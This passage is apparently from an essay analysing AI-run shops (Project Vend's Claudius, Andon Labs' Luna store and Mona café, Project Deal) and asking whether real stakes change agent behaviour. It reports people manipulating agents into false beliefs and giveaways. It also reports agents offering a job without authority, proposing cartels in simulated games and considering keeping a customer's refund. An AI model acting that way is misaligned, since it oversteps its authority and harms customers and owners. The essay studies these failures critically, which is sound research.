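In the simulated vending business, most of the dishonesty the agent faces comes from suppliers, whereas in the office it came from customers. One employee asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, and the deal nearly went ahead before another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Someone else persuaded Claudius that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", then had the name changed to "Big Mihir". Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive.

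Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. When one employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

After Anthropic made the agent better at refusing discounts, these customers adapted by switching to other tricks. A simulated customer that uses a price formula to decide whether to buy can't do this, so an agent can score well against such customers and still be easy to fool.

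Anthropic later handed control to reporters at the Wall Street Journal so that they could attack both versions of the shop. According to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock and that it went bankrupt. Because the reporters were looking for weaknesses and had a story to write, the result shows how badly an agent can fail under attack but little about how one would perform in ordinary trading.

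Real stakes may have had little to do with what happened. Anthropic's employees were having fun, and persuading an AI agent that you are its chief executive earns you no money. They might have tried just as hard in a simulated shop. If so, researchers could find most of the same weaknesses by inviting people to play the customers in a simulation, without handing out real goods.

### Luna's shop

Andon Labs has since opened businesses with larger budgets and human staff. Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026, run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude models. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and an instruction to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna decides on stock, prices, hiring and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna predicted a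 profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

The founders were right. After about five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for use of the model.

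The full loss is probably larger. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Rent and model fees together come to $57,500. Even if all the revenue went back into the budget, Luna had spent only about $60,000, leaving about $2,500 for stock, wages and equipment. Unless the landlord waived some rent, Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs from outside Luna's budget.

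With sales of about $4,000 a month, any manager would find that rent hard to cover. If half of each sale were profit before rent, the shop would have to sell $15,000 of goods a month to cover the rent. To know how much of the loss is Luna's fault, we would need to compare the shop with a similar one run by a human.

Luna's pricing probably didn't help. The shop charged $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally costs $25. An employee told reporters that much of the stock came from Amazon, where many customers could have ordered the same goods. Boutiques often charge more than online shops, and one book is a small sample, but an agent tracking its competitors would need a good reason to charge nearly twice the usual price for an identical product.

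Luna is much gentler with its staff. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look for its own policies and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Andon Labs staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue. A lateness rule, like a threat to start a price war, affects behaviour only if people expect someone to act on it.

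In July, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, the model that had proposed every cartel in the June Arena games and had considered keeping a customer's refund because the customer was simulated. The same model can therefore be ruthless in one setting and lenient in another. The shop differed from the Arena in its prompt, its task and its human supervisors, and being kind to a late employee does less harm than it seems to when nobody is waiting at the door. According to etailment, Petersson welcomes Luna's friendliness but notes that harsher models made more profit in the company's tests.

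### The café with no pastries

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its first two weeks in May favourably. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, reports that by November the café was still unprofitable and the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Mona had noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. At lunchtime, office workers and families came in, asked for food and left.

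A café that never throws anything away is ordering too little. If a cinnamon bun costs the café $1 and sells for $4, an extra bun is worth ordering whenever it has more than a one-in-four chance of selling. If the café orders 20 and sells 14, it throws away six and still makes $36. If it orders none, it makes nothing on buns and also loses sales of the coffee people would have bought with them.

After Mona stopped ordering food, its sales records could no longer show demand for it. Dou and colleagues identified the same problem in trading algorithms, which can stop making large purchases after a few unlucky losses. A barista could see customers leaving, but the wall phone for talking to Mona only repeated the opening hours. Andon Labs had upgraded Mona to a newer OpenAI model by then, but that doesn't seem to have solved the problem.

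### People, helpers and a patient owner

These shops differ from their simulated counterparts in many ways besides the stakes. People can say anything, and the Irn-Bru offer and the onion contract went far beyond the situations in a vending simulation. Anthropic gives this as a reason for running Project Vend, since simulations "only get you so far". But the benefit comes from having people there, so it would remain if they were playing for points.

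Human helpers also affect the results. In Project Vend, they stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. At Andon Market, a separate program monitors Luna and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and the lab has intervened several times over employment law. The workers are formally the lab's employees, with guaranteed pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but in the dismissal, at least, people prompted the decision and then approved it. The shops' takings and losses therefore depend on both the agent and its helpers. In a simulation, by contrast, nobody recovers the money an agent sends to a fraudulent supplier.

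The sums in an office shop are small enough to affect how people behave. Few customers would check the law or hire a lawyer over a $12 purchase, and few professional criminals would spend a week learning how to defraud such a small shop. Larger sums would attract more capable attackers, but suppliers and owners would also check more carefully. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, so an office shop's losses can't simply be scaled up to estimate a supermarket's.

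Finally, Andon Labs can afford to lose money on the shop. A shopkeeper who depended on the shop's income would probably have lowered the price of the book, brought back the pastries or switched the agent off. Andon Labs learns something from leaving the mistake in place, and gets publicity. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls Andon Market a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. That may be unfair to the research, but a firm that benefits from news coverage has less reason to stop a loss. These agents therefore faced less pressure from their owners than most commercial agents would, even though the money was real.

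### Has any trial isolated the stakes?

Project Deal came closest to isolating the effect of real stakes. Runs A and D had the same participants, belongings and model, but only the deals in Run A led to an exchange of goods. People could also watch Run A on Slack, but not Run D. Anthropic designed the runs to compare models, but the number of deals in each run allows a rough check on whether stakes mattered. Run A had 186 deals and the other three averaged about 199, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

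Even a detailed comparison of those two runs couldn't reveal much about stakes. Participants learned which run was real only after the trading had finished, and if nobody told the agents either, nothing in the prompts could have made the agents bargain differently. Participants also couldn't intervene in response to a bad deal. In the interviews, they had named their prices expecting to hand over actual belongings, so real stakes influenced all four runs.

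To isolate the effect of the stakes, Anthropic would need to vary them before the interviews. It could tell half of a new group that they will exchange their goods and the other half that the exercise is imaginary, then run the same agents for both halves. Holt and Laury's gamblers became more cautious only when large prizes were real, so owners might set different minimum prices for a snowboard they will actually give up. If they did, the agents' deals would change because their instructions had changed, even if the agents did not care about the stakes.

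The office shop would need a different test, because the stakes there can affect how people deal with the agent. Anthropic could let employees haggle with copies of Claudius that have the same stock and history, and choose at random which employees get to keep what they talk it out of. If both groups got about the same number of free tungsten cubes, the agent's weakness would come from dealing with inventive people. If the employees who could keep the cubes got many more, losses in simulated shops would be lower than in real ones, even with human customers.
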